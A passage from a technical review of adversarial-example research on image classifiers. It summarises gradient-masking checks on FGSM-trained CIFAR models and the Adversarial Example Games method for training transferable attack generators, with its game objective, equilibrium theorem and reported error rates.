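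Jiang and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.90% accuracy on FGSM examples made with a copy trained the same way, but only 64.28% on those made with a PGD-trained copy. The classifier was vulnerable to one-step changes, but FGSM didn't find them when it used the gradients of the FGSM-trained copy.

Gradient masking can weaken a one-pass generator in two ways, because the generator attacks in one step and learns through the classifier's gradient. Jiang and colleagues checked their main classifiers for masking in several ways. More PGD steps made the attack stronger, transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones, and the classifier trained with the gradient attacker had 82.67% accuracy under 100,000 random perturbations per image.

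Classifiers trained with a smaller, faster version of their gradient attacker did less well on such checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 53.02% under PGD but 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 26.58% under one step of FGSM and 27.37% under 20 steps of PGD. An iterative attack should not do worse than a single step, so the gradient was probably misleading there, though the difference is less than a percentage point.

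### The same game played by the attacker

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) trains the same two networks but keeps the generator instead of the classifier. The generator is then used to attack a separate classifier that the attacker can't see or query. The attacker knows only what kind of classifier it is. During training, the original classifier keeps learning to label the generator's images correctly, so attacks that exploit its quirks stop working and the generator has to find weaknesses that are harder to remove.

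The game is

max over g, min over f of the average of L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) + λ · L(f(x), y)

where z is a random choice that lets the generator attack one image in several ways. The λ term keeps the surrogate accurate on ordinary images, as a real victim would be.

Bose and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this game has an equilibrium where the attacker's max-min and the defender's min-max have the same value v. No classifier in the class can reduce the objective below v against the equilibrium generator. For linear classifiers, the best generator changes the input in the same way as the best attack in the linear example at the start.

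The theorem's conditions are strong. The generator must be able to represent any function within the budget, and mixing two classifiers from the class must give another classifier in the class. The mixing condition holds for the class of all functions and for linear classifiers on fixed features, but not for neural networks with a fixed architecture. Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees almost no success against a classifier in the class that resists every perturbation within the budget, because such a classifier brings v close to its minimum.

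The experiments are more persuasive. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the generator transferred better than four iterative attacks. The table gives average error rates on four network designs other than the surrogate's, next to those for DIM, the best of the four:

| Surrogate | DIM | Adversarial Example Games |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.9% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16 | 62.1% | 91.2% |

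The advantage mostly disappeared when the victim and surrogate had the same architecture. With training data similar but not identical to the victim's, the generator succeeded 87.0% of the time and DIM 84.0%. With the same training data, DIM was slightly ahead, 99.9% to 98.5%. Training was also unreliable. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, the generator caused an error rate of 40.8% on VGG-16 in one version and 86.2% in a later one, compared with 68.3% for DIM.

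Bose and colleagues got the best attacks when they also trained the surrogate on other kinds of adversarial examples, such as those from PGD. As with M3D, some of the gain may come from the hardened surrogate rather than the game. Running DIM on the final surrogate would separate the two effects.

The generator's success against defended classifiers depended on the defence. Four CIFAR-10 classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples from a fixed group of other models. Their error rates were between 12.8% and 21.5% without an attack, and the generator raised them to between 41.4% and 52.2%. It raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier only from 12.9% to 21.6%, though the best iterative attack reached just 17.2%. Bose and colleagues left it to future work to scale the game up to ImageNet and to test whether the classifier it produces is itself a good defence.
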